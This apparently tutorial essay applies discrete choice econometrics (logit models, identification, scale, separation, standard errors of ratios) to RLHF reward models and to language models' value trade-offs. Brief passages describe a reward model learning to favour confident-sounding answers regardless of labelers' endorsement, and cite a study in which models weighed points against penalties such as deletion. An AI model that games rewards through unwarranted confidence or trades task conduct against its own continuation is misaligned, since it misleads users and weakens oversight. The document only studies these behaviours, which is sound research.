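# Recovering Value Weights from Choices: Discrete Choice Econometrics for AI Alignment

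## Choices, values and the random utility model

Discrete choice econometrics is a branch of economics and statistics that infers preferences from choices. Its data are records of people picking one option from a short list, such as a commuter driving instead of taking the bus, or a family settling in one suburb rather than another. From many such records, an economist estimates how much each feature of the options mattered, for instance how much extra fare a commuter will pay to save ten minutes. Companies that build AI systems gather the same kind of data. They ask people, called labelers, which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and use many labelers' choices to train the AI.

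The two answers often differ on more than one value at once. Suppose a user asks how to clear a badly blocked drain. One answer explains in full how to use a strong caustic cleaner. The other recommends a milder method, leaves out the strongest product and includes two sentences on gloves and ventilation. A labeler who picks the second answer gives up some helpfulness for some safety. Discrete choice methods aim to estimate how much helpfulness labelers will give up for a given gain in safety. One pick isn't enough to estimate this, but a few thousand may be if the comparisons and assumptions are suitable.

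### A weighted sum of attributes

Say that reviewers score every answer from 0 to 10 on helpfulness and on safety. These scores are *attributes*, measured features of an option that stand for values. The caustic answer, A, gets 8 for helpfulness and 4 for safety; the milder answer, B, gets 5 and 7. The simplest account of the labeler gives each answer a *systematic utility* that adds up its attributes:

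$$V = \beta_h \times \text{helpfulness} + \beta_s \times \text{safety}$$

The two coefficients are *value weights*, which measure how much one more point of each attribute adds to an option's utility for this labeler. With $\beta_h = 0.4$ and $\beta_s = 0.8$, answer A has a utility of 6.4 and answer B has a utility of 7.6. The exchange rate is the ratio $\beta_s/\beta_h = 2$, so the labeler would give up two points of helpfulness for one point of safety.

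A weighted sum assumes that a step from 1 to 2 on safety is worth exactly as much to the labeler as a step from 8 to 9. A labeler who cares only whether safety meets some minimum does not fit this assumption. An analyst can add a threshold or a squared term as a further attribute, and everything below still applies.

Real labelers do not always pick the option with the highest sum, either. They get tired, disagree with one another, and react to things the scores don't measure, such as tone. The *random utility model* allows for this by adding a noise term $\varepsilon$ to each option. The total utility of option $j$ is then $U_j = V_j + \varepsilon_j$, and the agent picks the option with the highest total. In *Discrete Choice Modeling*, Betancourt (2026) uses "agent" for people, animals, companies and whole communities, and the term also covers a language model that picks between options.

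### From Gumbel noise to the logit

To turn utilities into probabilities, the model needs a distribution for the noise. The Gumbel distribution is usually used because it keeps the algebra simple. It has a single peak and a longer tail on the right, and it is a limiting distribution for the largest of many random draws. In its standard form, the probability that the noise falls below $x$ is $F(x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$.

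Take a *menu*, meaning the set of options on offer in one choice, and let each option have independent Gumbel noise. Option $j$ wins with total utility $u$ if its own total equals $u$ and every other total falls below $u$. Summing over all possible values of $u$ gives

$$P(j) = \int f(u - V_j)\prod_{k \neq j} F(u - V_k)\,du, \qquad f(x) = e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x}).$$

The exponentials multiply together, and the integrand becomes $e^{V_j}e^{-u}\exp(-S e^{-u})$, where $S = \sum_k e^{V_k}$ runs over the whole menu. Substituting $t = e^{-u}$ leaves $e^{V_j}\int_0^\infty e^{-St}\,dt$, and therefore

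$$P(j) = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}.$$

This is the *logit* model. Machine learning researchers know the right-hand side as the softmax function. With two options it reduces to

$$P(B \text{ over } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_B - V_A)}} = \sigma(V_B - V_A),$$

which is the *Bradley-Terry model*, named after two statisticians who published it for paired comparisons in 1952. There is a shortcut to the same result: the difference of two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out when it sets up its model of annotators. For the drain answers the gap in utility is 1.2, and $\sigma(1.2)$ is about 0.77. The labeler picks the safer answer 77% of the time.

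The logit formula assumes Gumbel noise, and other noise distributions give other formulas. Gaussian noise gives the probit model, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) lists under its older name, Thurstone–Mosteller. With the same noise variance, the two models differ little in the middle of the range, where a 77% choice probability under the logit becomes about 75% under the probit. They differ much more in the tails. If one answer leads by 6 units of utility, the labeler picks the worse one about once in 400 comparisons under the logit and about once in 2,100 under the probit. The noise assumption therefore matters when rare, bad choices are a concern. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the random utility structure but lets the data determine the shape of the curve instead of assuming it is logistic.

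Researchers have disagreed from the start about what the noise is. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) contrasts a psychological reading, in which individual choice is intrinsically probabilistic, with an economic one, in which each person chooses deterministically and the randomness reflects what the analyst does not know. The 77% could thus describe one labeler who wavers, or a hundred labelers of whom 77 always pick B and 23 always pick A. McFadden (1976) observed in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that the two readings are formally equivalent when each person makes a single choice. The difference matters to a developer, however, because in the second case a minority of labelers holds different values.

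### From Thurstone to McFadden

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the first random utility model in 1927, for judgements about pairs of stimuli, with Gaussian noise. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the softmax formula without mentioning noise, from the axiom that the odds between two options stay the same when others join the menu. According to Train (2009), in *Logit*, Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that Luce's axioms are consistent with utility maximisation, Anthony Marley showed that Gumbel noise produces the formula, and Daniel McFadden proved the converse, that if the formula holds, the noise must be Gumbel. The converse requires the noise terms to be independent and identically distributed, and McFadden's own papers call the distribution "Weibull". McFadden's argument circulated in 1972 as a working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*,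 and was published in 1974. He shared the Nobel prize in economics for this work in 2000.

McFadden also put the model to a public test on BART, the new rail system being built in San Francisco. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. His team surveyed travellers before the opening and forecast 6.3%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden later conceded in ACCESS Magazine that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how much they would use buses once BART was running. Errors that offset each other are tolerable in transport planning, but not when the goal is to recover the weights themselves, because a model with the wrong weights can still predict a total very well.

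### Reward models are logit estimates

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for fitting a language model to people's preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe it in three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers written by people. They then collect comparisons from labelers and fit a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

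The middle stage is a discrete choice estimate. Let $r(x, y)$ be the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and write $y_w$ for the answer the labeler picked and $y_l$ for the one the labeler rejected. Training searches for the scores that maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

This is the log-likelihood of a two-option logit, with $r$ in place of $V$. If the reward model scores answer B 1.2 higher than answer A, a labeler who picks B contributes log 0.77, or about −0.26, and a labeler who picks A contributes log 0.23, or about −1.46. During training, picks of B widen the gap and picks of A narrow it, until the two effects balance. *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Koyejo, equates utility in choice modelling with reward in reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization, a popular variant, skips the separate reward model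 but assumes the same logistic curve.

The resemblance is closest when the last layer of the reward model is linear. The score is then a weighted sum of features that the network extracts from the text, and fitting it amounts, as Liu and colleagues note, to a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. The drain example has the same structure with two features, while the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA has 4,096 and GPT-3 has 12,288. None of these features is labelled "safety". A reward model therefore estimates an answer's total utility but leaves the exchange rate between values implicit in its coefficients. To recover that rate, an analyst has to replace the unlabelled features with measured attributes, or relate the scores to such attributes afterwards.

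The last stage of RLHF also produces a softmax. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the optimal policy for an agent that maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength $\tau$, for departing from a default policy $\pi_0$. This policy chooses answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. A perfectly optimised language model would thus answer like a logit agent whose utility combines the reward with the answer's log-probability under $\pi_0$. The logit model can therefore describe both the people who label the data and the language model they help to train.

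### What it takes for a weight to be identified

Fitting a model always produces numbers, but they are meaningful only if the value weights are *identified*. A value weight is identified if the choice probabilities, together with the model's assumptions, determine it uniquely. This definition assumes that the analyst knows those probabilities exactly, as if from what *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018) calls "unlimited amounts of whatever type of data we have". Whether the actual dataset is large enough is a separate question that comes after identification.

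The drain example shows the difference. Suppose the developer collects only comparisons like A against B, in which the safer answer gains three points of safety and loses three of helpfulness, and labelers pick the safer answer 77% of the time. This determines only that $3\beta_s - 3\beta_h = 1.2$, so any pair of weights in which $\beta_s$ exceeds $\beta_h$ by 0.4 fits perfectly. The developer then adds a second kind of comparison, in which one answer is four points more helpful and one point less safe.

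| $\beta_h$ | $\beta_s$ | Helpfulness points per safety point | Picks of the safer answer, first comparison | Picks of the more helpful answer, second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 77% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 77% | 69% |
| 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 77% | 99.6% |

Even ten million comparisons of the first kind would not distinguish the three rows, but comparisons of the second kind do. If labelers pick the more helpful answer in the second kind 69% of the time, then $4\beta_h - \beta_s = 0.8$, and the two equations have a single solution, $\beta_h = 0.4$ and $\beta_s = 0.8$.

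The amount of data begins to matter only at this point. With 100 comparisons of A against B, the estimated utility gap of 1.2 has a standard error of about 0.24; with 10,000, the standard error is about 0.024. More labels reduce this sampling uncertainty but not the uncertainty in the table's first comparison.

No set of comparisons can fully identify a utility function. Adding 100 to the utility of every answer changes no choices, because only differences in utility enter the formula. Zeng and colleagues point out that many reward functions therefore fit the same comparisons equally well, and that the reward becomes unique once the analyst knows its value for one reference option. This is mostly harmless for value weights, since the constant cancels. However, a reward of 7.6 has no meaning by itself, and the weight of an attribute that never differs between the two answers cannot be estimated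 from the data. The noise level is also unknown, so the data determine the ratios between weights but not their absolute sizes.

Lewbel writes that identification "(even in purely experimental settings) always requires a model". The solution 0.4 and 0.8, for example, assumes Gumbel noise and a utility that is linear in the scores. If either assumption fails, the equations still have a unique solution, but it is wrong.

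### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

In the logit, the ratio of two options' choice probabilities is $P(B)/P(A) = e^{V_B - V_A}$, because the sum in the denominator cancels. The odds between two options therefore do not change when a third is added. This property, called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), is both the model's great convenience and its best-known fault.

Suppose that the labeler now sees a third answer, C, which is answer B with a few words changed. It has the same scores and the same utility of 7.6. The odds of B against A were 3.3 to 1, and the logit keeps them there:

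| | A (caustic) | B (milder) | C (B reworded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu of A and B | 23% | 77% | not offered |
| Menu of A, B and C, by the logit | 13% | 43% | 43% |
| Menu of A, B and C, if C only splits B's share | 23% | 38% | 38% |

The logit predicts that answer A, the caustic one, loses almost half its support when answer C, a paraphrase of B, is added. But a labeler who preferred A to B would presumably also prefer A to C, and the last row reflects this. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, and McFadden illustrated it with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. The logit goes wrong by assuming *independent* noise. Whatever put a labeler off B, perhaps its fussy tone, also puts them off C, so the two noise terms should be correlated.

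IIA does simplify estimation. An analyst can estimate weights from part of a menu and predict choices from any other menu without further data, which lets a reward model trained on pairs rank dozens of candidate answers. Training on pairs also hides failures of IIA, because no pair ever gains a third option. Betancourt warns that data from a single menu cannot show how choices shift when the menu changes. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, argue that assuming IIA in RLHF amounts to assuming one utility function for all users, because under independent noise a labeler's past choices carry no information about that labeler's next one. The assumption of a single utility function is false where labelers differ in their weights.

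### Hypothetical choices, behaviour and endorsed values

Economists distinguish *revealed preferences*, which they infer from real choices, from *stated preferences*, which they infer from answers to hypothetical questions. The two can differ, and Betancourt cautions against applying utilities from one setting to the other. Real choices have consequences for the people making them, but they cover only options that already exist. Surveys can include any option, and McFadden came to think that well-structured hypothetical questions greatly improve forecasts of demand for new products.

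Labeling falls between the two. The labeler's choice affects how an AI behaves, but the labeler does not have a blocked drain and will not breathe the fumes. The weight on safety that an analyst estimates from such choices may therefore differ from the weight the same person would show when clearing a drain at home. The gap can be as wide for language models, because picking the cautious option in a written dilemma does not show what a model will do when it controls a real account or machine.

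A second gap lies between a weight that describes behaviour and a value the agent would endorse. McFadden gives the example of drivers, who respond more strongly to parking charges than to the depreciation of their cars. A logit fitted to their trips would correctly describe their behaviour by giving a dollar of parking a larger weight than a dollar of depreciation, but few drivers would defend the difference if asked to think about it. Likewise, if hurried labelers favour answers that sound confident, a reward model will put a positive weight on sounding confident, and the AI will learn to sound that way whether or not the labelers would approve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that optimising an AI against learned preferences is not an analysis of anyone's welfare unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation, meaning that its numbers correspond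 to something in the chooser. Some critics doubt that choices can ever justify such an interpretation. The random utility model assumes stable weights, and a good fit to the comparisons does not show that the labeler would endorse them.

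## Estimating relative weights when the noise level is unknown

The weights of 0.4 and 0.8 in the drain example have no unit. The logit formula assumes noise of a standard size and expresses every weight as a multiple of it. Nobody observes the noise directly, so an agent with strong values and a lot of noise can make the same choices as an agent with weak values and little noise.

To see what the choices still determine, let the size of the noise vary. Write the total utility of option $j$ as

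$$U_j = V^*_j + \varepsilon_j/\lambda,$$

where $V^*_j$ is the underlying systematic utility, $\varepsilon_j$ is standard Gumbel noise and $\lambda$ is the *scale*, which is larger when choices are less noisy. Multiplying every total by $\lambda$ does not change which one is highest, so this agent makes the same choices as one with utility $\lambda V^*_j + \varepsilon_j$. For two options,

$$P(B \text{ over } A) = \sigma\big(\lambda (V^*_B - V^*_A)\big).$$

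Each underlying weight $\beta^*$ now appears only in the product $\lambda\beta^*$. Doubling both the weights and the noise leaves this product, and therefore every choice probability, unchanged. A constant added to every utility still cancels, even if it differs between prompts. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) includes such a prompt-specific term in its model of how language models choose between investments. The ratio of two weights can still be estimated, because $\lambda\beta^*_s / \lambda\beta^*_h = \beta^*_s/\beta^*_h$.

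### Two agents with the same exchange rate

Suppose two agents each compare answers that differ only by one point of helpfulness, and then answers that differ only by one point of safety. For each comparison, let $p$ be the share of the time an agent chooses the answer with the extra point. The log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, undo the logistic curve and give the estimated weights.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
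|---|---|---|
| Picks the answer with one more helpfulness point | 73% | 62% |
| Picks the answer with one more safety point | 88% | 73% |
| Estimated weights on helpfulness and safety | 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Predicted split, two helpfulness points against one safety point | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Predicted picks of the safer answer, one point against one point | 73% | 62% |

We can't tell from the choices whether Agent 1 cares twice as much about safety as Agent 2, because Agent 2 may have weaker values, or the same values and twice the noise. Both agents weigh safety twice as much as helpfulness, so both should pick each answer equally often when one is two points more helpful and the other is one point safer. They differ in how reliably they pick the better answer, so predicting their choices requires the scale as well as the ratio. A later section on comparing agents covers how to judge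 whether two agents' ratios are equal, given sampling error.

An analyst has to fix the scale before estimating anything. Helveston (2022) describes two ways to do this in *logitr*, a paper on software for fitting choice models. The usual way is to divide everything by the size of the noise, which fixes the noise at a standard size and leaves all the weights to be estimated. This gives weights of 1 and 2 for Agent 1, and 0.5 and 1 for Agent 2. The other way is to divide everything by one of the weights. If the helpfulness weight is set to 1, both agents have weights of 1 and 2, but the noise has size 1 for Agent 1 and size 2 for Agent 2. This does not show that the agents care equally about helpfulness, because the analyst set both helpfulness weights to 1.

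The estimated ratio is reliable only if the noise is the same size in every comparison. Suppose that Agent 1 finds helpfulness harder to judge than safety, and has twice as much noise in the helpfulness comparisons. The underlying weights are then equal, and the estimated ratio of 2 is an artefact. Buchanan and Foster make the assumption of equal noise explicit by holding their scale constant across prompts. A direct choice between two points of helpfulness and one of safety can check the ratio. Agent 1 would split evenly if the ratio were 2, but would pick helpfulness between 73% and 88% of the time, depending on the noise level, if the weights were equal. Even splits are the most robust evidence about a ratio, because with two options and symmetric noise, equal utilities give 50–50 at any noise level.

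Work on language models follows the same convention. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to diagnose a patient as ill or well, or to defer. They fitted a logit with costs for false positives, false negatives and deferrals, fixed the noise at 1, and reported only the costs of a false negative and of a deferral relative to a false positive. For example, leaving deferral aside, a model that treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose illness whenever it puts the probability above 20%, however noisy its choices are.

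### Maximum likelihood

Real data usually include more than two choice shares. They may come from hundreds of comparisons, each varying several attributes, and no single set of weights will reproduce every observed share. Maximum likelihood finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

For each kind of comparison $j$, let $d_j$ be the list of attribute differences between the first answer and the second, $n_j$ the number of times the agent faced it, and $Y_j$ the number of times the agent picked the first answer. The log-likelihood is

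$$\ell(\beta) = \sum_j \Big[ Y_j \log p_j + (n_j - Y_j)\log(1-p_j) \Big], \qquad p_j = \sigma(\beta \cdot d_j).$$

This is the objective for training a reward model, with identical comparisons grouped together and a weighted sum of attributes in place of the network's score. At the maximum its slope is zero in every direction:

$$\sum_j (Y_j - n_j p_j)\, d_j = 0.$$

Suppose that, across the pairs where the agent picked the first answer, the first answers scored 140 more safety points in total than the second answers. The fitted model must also predict a total of 140, and the same holds for every other attribute. If a model predicts a smaller safety total, raising its safety weight improves the fit.

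The matrix of second derivatives is $-\sum_j n_j\, p_j(1-p_j)\, d_j d_j^{\top}$. No term in the sum can be negative in any direction, so the minus sign makes the log-likelihood *concave*, meaning that it never curves upwards. Concavity also follows from the form of the log-likelihood, because $\log\sigma(z)$ is concave in $z$, the utility gap $z$ is linear in the weights, and a sum of concave functions is concave. Bierlaire and Helveston both credit the result to McFadden's 1974 paper, and it holds for menus of any size. If there is a maximum, an optimiser that keeps climbing will approach the same one from any starting point. The guarantee requires utility to be linear in its parameters, so it covers training a reward model's last layer with the rest of the network frozen, but not training the whole network.

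A concave log-likelihood can still be flat at its maximum, so that different sets of weights fit the choices equally well. This happens whenever the weights are not identified, as when the developer in the drain example compared only answers like A and B.

### The standard error of a ratio

Suppose each agent makes 100 choices of each kind and the counts match the percentages in the table. The curvature of the log-likelihood gives the standard errors of the weights, which for Agent 1 are 0.23 for helpfulness and 0.31 for safety. But we want to estimate the ratio $r = \beta_s/\beta_h$, and errors in both weights affect it.

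The *Delta method* carries the errors through with a first derivative. If the two estimates are off by small amounts $e_s$ and $e_h$, the ratio is off by roughly $r(e_s/\beta_s - e_h/\beta_h)$. Squaring this and averaging gives

$$\text{se}(r) = |r|\sqrt{\frac{\text{se}_s^2}{\beta_s^2} + \frac{\text{se}_h^2}{\beta_h^2} - \frac{2\,\text{cov}_{sh}}{\beta_s\beta_h}}.$$

The last term accounts for correlation between the errors in the two estimates, and it is zero here because each comparison varies only one attribute. Daly, Hess and de Jong (2011), in *Calculating errors for measures derived from choice modelling estimates*, showed that a ratio of two maximum likelihood estimates is itself a maximum likelihood estimate. They also showed that the Delta formula gives the ratio's correct large-sample standard error, the smallest that theory allows, although textbooks usually present the formula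 as an approximation.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness weight (standard error) | 0.99 (0.23) | 0.49 (0.21) |
| Safety weight (standard error) | 1.99 (0.31) | 0.99 (0.23) |
| Ratio (Delta standard error) | 2.0 (0.55) | 2.0 (0.97) |
| 95% interval from the Delta method | 0.9 to 3.1 | 0.1 to 3.9 |
| 95% interval from the likelihood ratio | 1.2 to 3.7 | 0.9 to 11 |

Noise does not shift the ratio, but it makes the ratio much harder to measure. The last two rows also differ, by a large amount for Agent 2. The helpfulness weight in the denominator is only 2.4 standard errors from zero. If its true value is closer to 0.1 than to 0.5, the ratio is very large, and a symmetric interval around 2 does not account for that possibility.

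Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Carson and Czajkowski (2019), in *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay*, considered two weights, each estimated at 1 and barely significant at the 5% level. They drew values for both from normal distributions and divided one by the other. The standard deviation of the ratios rose from 0.82 with 100 draws to nearly 12,800 with 100 million, because a few denominators were almost exactly zero. They concluded that the standard error of a ratio is undefined, and proposed forcing the denominator to be positive by writing it as an exponential.

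Daly, Hess and Ortúzar (2023), in *Estimating willingness-to-pay from discrete choice models*, replied that estimates are normal only in the large-sample limit and close to the maximum, so the ratio of two exactly normal variables tells us little about the ratio of two estimates. They resampled Swiss data on rail travellers, 200 times for each sample size, to see how the estimated value of an hour's travel time varied. With all 388 travellers, the spread across resamples was 3.26 francs, close to the theoretical standard error of 3.33. With 50 travellers, the spread was 38.67 francs against a theoretical 13.88, and the weight on cost had the wrong sign in four resamples. The exponential version did far worse, with a spread of 6,656 francs. It also hides wrong signs, which are useful warnings of a problem with the data.

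The reply is convincing on the theory and on the exponential remedy, but its results for 50 travellers support the original practical warning. The two sides end up with similar rules of thumb. Carson and Czajkowski cite an old recommendation that the denominator should be at least 8.75 standard errors from zero, and Daly and colleagues suggest that around 6 or 8 might be enough. Neither agent in the table meets these thresholds. To reach 8, Agent 1 would need about 330 helpfulness comparisons and Agent 2 about 1,130.

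With less data than that, the likelihood-ratio interval is a better choice. The analyst fixes the ratio at a trial value, refits the model under that restriction, and keeps the value if the log-likelihood drops by less than 1.92. This takes more computing, but it follows the actual shape of the likelihood. It also gives equivalent limits whether the ratio is safety over helpfulness or helpfulness over safety, unlike the Delta interval. For Agent 2, the Delta interval for safety over helpfulness is 0.1 to 3.9, but computing the interval for helpfulness over safety and inverting its limits gives 1.05 to 32.

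### One attribute as the unit

An analyst can also estimate the ratio directly. Factoring the helpfulness weight out of the utility gives

$$V = \beta_h\,(\text{helpfulness} + r \times \text{safety}).$$

Everything in the bracket is measured in points of helpfulness, and the fit returns $r$ with its own standard error. Economists call this form "willingness-to-pay space" because their unit is usually money. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) also reports its results in money, but it uses the older method of fitting an ordinary logit to each language model's choices and calculating the model's willingness to pay from the coefficients.

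Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, argues that with fixed weights the two forms are the same model in different units of utility, just as travel time can be recorded in hours or minutes. For any $\beta_h$ and $\beta_s$, exactly one $r$ gives the same utilities, provided $\beta_h$ is not zero, so both forms have the same maximum likelihood, ratio and standard error. On the Swiss rail data, both reached a log-likelihood of −1665.699 and valued a minute of travel time at 0.4534 francs, with standard errors of 0.0283 and 0.0285. Some applied papers treat the two forms as rival models and report that one fits better. With fixed weights, if the fits differ noticeably, either one of them failed to converge or the analyst accidentally specified different models.

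Hess also corrects some common misreadings. Setting the coefficient on helpfulness to 1 inside the bracket does not restrict the model, because it still estimates $\beta_h$ outside the bracket. The unit can be any attribute the agent gives some weight, not just money, so the drain example could also use points of safety. An agent that ignores helpfulness altogether has no exchange rate in points of helpfulness.

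Estimating the ratio directly has a practical cost. The utility now contains the product $\beta_h r$, so it is no longer linear in its parameters and the log-likelihood is no longer concave. Hess points out that an optimiser started with the wrong sign for $\beta_h$ can drift towards zero while $r$ grows without bound. Helveston's software guards against this by restarting from many random points. With fixed weights, it is usually simpler to fit the ordinary form and divide. (With weights that vary randomly across people the two forms can become different models, which a later section takes up.)

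The parameter $r$ equals the exchange rate only when utility is a plain weighted sum. Suppose extra helpfulness matters less the more there already is, so the analyst enters the logarithm of helpfulness in the utility function. The exchange rate is then the coefficient ratio times the current level of helpfulness. If the ratio is 0.25, a small gain in safety is worth one point of helpfulness per point of safety for an answer that scores 4 on helpfulness, and two points for an answer that scores 8. Anyone reporting a single exchange rate should also give the helpfulness level at which it applies.

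### Agents without noise

The estimates so far have relied on the agent making mistakes. We estimated Agent 1's helpfulness weight from how often it picked the less helpful of two otherwise identical answers, which was 27% of the time. An agent without noise would pick the better answer every time, whether the two differed in helpfulness or in safety, so its choices would show only that both weights are positive. A language model that always outputs its top-scoring answer instead of sampling behaves this way on a fixed set of prompts.

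Only choices that involve a trade-off are informative about such an agent, and each one yields an inequality. Suppose Agent 3 chooses between one extra point of safety and some number of extra points of helpfulness. It takes the safety point over 1 or 1.5 points of helpfulness, but not over 2.5 or 3. The choice at 1.5 implies that $r$ is above 1.5, and the choice at 2.5 implies that it is below 2.5. Any ratio between these bounds explains all four choices perfectly, so repeating the same comparisons will not narrow the range.

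A logit model fails when fitted to the same four choices. For three candidate ratios, the table shows the joint probability of the four choices as the weights increase with their ratio held fixed.

| Ratio $r$ | Helpfulness weight 1 | Helpfulness weight 10 | Helpfulness weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.193 | 0.729 | 0.99995 |
| 2.0 | 0.207 | 0.987 | above 0.99999 |
| 2.4 | 0.193 | 0.729 | 0.99995 |

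Larger weights always fit better because they amount to less noise, so the likelihood approaches 1 without reaching it, and no finite weights maximise it. The likelihood approaches 1 for all three ratios, so it does not determine the ratio either. Statisticians call this *complete separation*, meaning that some set of weights gives every chosen option a strictly higher value than its alternatives. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) notes that a maximum can fail to exist even when observations far outnumber the parameters, so a large dataset does not guarantee that one exists.

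Agent 3's choices are more informative if it also faces exactly two points of helpfulness against one of safety and, over several trials, picks each side some of the time. Statisticians call this *quasi-complete separation*, meaning that some weights predict every choice correctly except for exact ties. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes how the likelihood then stays below 1 while some of the fitted probabilities reach 1. The logit still has no finite estimate, as *Tail variation and separation in reference-ratio categorical regression* (2026) confirms. But the weights can now grow only in the proportion that preserves the tie, which fixes the ratio of the safety weight to the helpfulness weight at 2.

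Software often returns finite weights even when the coefficients diverge. An optimiser stops when further improvements become too small, and may report weights such as 30 and 55 with very large standard errors. Those weights reflect the stopping rule. A penalty on large weights, which is common in machine learning, also produces a finite answer, but the penalty then sets the scale and helps determine the ratio within the range the choices allow. The fitted probabilities are more reliable. According to *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), they can converge to a meaningful rule for classifying cases while the coefficients go to infinity. However, a fitted probability of exactly 0 or 1 does not prove certainty. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) treats it as a sign of a diverging coefficient, because finite coefficients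 cannot produce it.

Language models give consistent answers often enough for this to matter. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which the highest-scoring move brought a penalty, such as deletion or less computing power, with a stated severity from 0 to 10. They ran each prompt 50 times per severity level and fitted a logit of the choice on severity. The switch point, where the model is equally likely to take the points or give them up, is minus the intercept divided by the slope, another ratio of coefficients. When severity perfectly separated a model's choices, the software raised an error and the researchers recorded a p-value of 0.0.

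That convention is a poor one because the test divides the slope by its standard error, and neither is finite under perfect separation. There may well be overwhelming evidence that the model responds to severity, but showing this requires a different test, such as one that compares the likelihood with and without the severity term. The switch point can be found without a regression. If a model always takes the points up to severity 5 and never from severity 6 onwards, it switches between 5 and 6.

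A bracket like this can be narrowed by repeatedly testing its midpoint. Starting from a range of 0 to 10, seven such comparisons locate a noise-free agent's exchange rate to within 0.08. For Agent 1, reducing the standard error of the ratio to 0.05 with the comparisons used above would take about 12,000 choices of each kind. The midpoint method is reliable only if the agent makes no errors, since one wrong answer early on sends the search into the wrong half of the range. Repeating a few comparisons with the wording or the order of the answers changed is an easy way to check whether the agent is as consistent as it looks.

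## Choosing comparisons that tell one value from another

As the drain example showed, whether a weight is identified depends on the comparisons the agent faces. A researcher who designs the comparisons can check in advance that they will identify the weights, and can often estimate them much more precisely from the same number of labels.

### From values to measured attributes

Some attributes can be measured directly from the text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in reward models, measures length as the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in an answer, and structure as whether the answer contains a list. Helpfulness and safety require judgement, and judges disagree. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 language models labelled 514 questions on 15 features, and they agreed more about surface features than about subjective ones.

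Disagreement between reviewers matters because errors in a score shrink the estimated weight on it. Suppose reviewers score helpfulness accurately, but half of the variation in the differences between answers' safety scores is error. The estimated safety weight then falls by roughly half, and the exchange rate drops from 2 to about 1, although the labelers' values haven't changed. Averaging the scores of four reviewers with independent errors raises the accurate share of that variation from 50% to 80%. Averaging doesn't help if the agent sees the answers differently from all the reviewers. *AI Revealed Preferences* found that models strongly avoided questions they judged to have certain features, even when other models disagreed.

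Each score also needs a definition that people interpret the same way. Bliemer and Rose (2021), in *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments*, warn that "medium quality" means different things to different people, and advise describing each level by specific characteristics. For the drain answers, a safety score of 4 might mean "names the hazard but gives no precautions". An attribute whose levels have no natural order, such as tone, enters the model as a set of yes-or-no variables, each with its own weight relative to a base category.

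A weight per unit measures importance only once the analyst states a range. *Sample Size Requirements for Discrete-Choice Experiments in Healthcare* (de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues, 2015) uses a study of osteoporosis drugs that shows why.

| Attribute | Weight per unit | Range in the study | Change in utility over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.028 per percentage point | 5% to 50% | 1.26 |
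| Nausea | −1.10 if present | no or yes | 1.10 |
| Cost | −0.0015 per euro | €0 to €720 | 1.08 |
| Treatment duration | −0.04 per year | 1 to 10 years | 0.36 |

The weight on nausea is over 700 times the weight on a euro, but across the ranges in the study, nausea and cost mattered about equally. If the highest price had been €240, cost would have looked a third as important. The claim "safety matters twice as much as helpfulness" is therefore incomplete without units, which could be points on two stated scales or the change from the worst to the best answer in a stated set.

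### The information matrix and the rank condition

The curvature of the log-likelihood, which gave the standard errors in the previous section, also measures how much a planned set of comparisons can reveal. With its sign reversed, it is the *Fisher information matrix*:

$$F = \sum_j n_j\,p_j(1-p_j)\,d_j d_j^{\top}.$$

The symbols $n_j$, $p_j$ and $d_j$ mean the same as in the log-likelihood. The inverse of $F$ approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights. Because $F$ depends on choice probabilities, an analyst with a reasonable guess at them can calculate it before collecting any labels.

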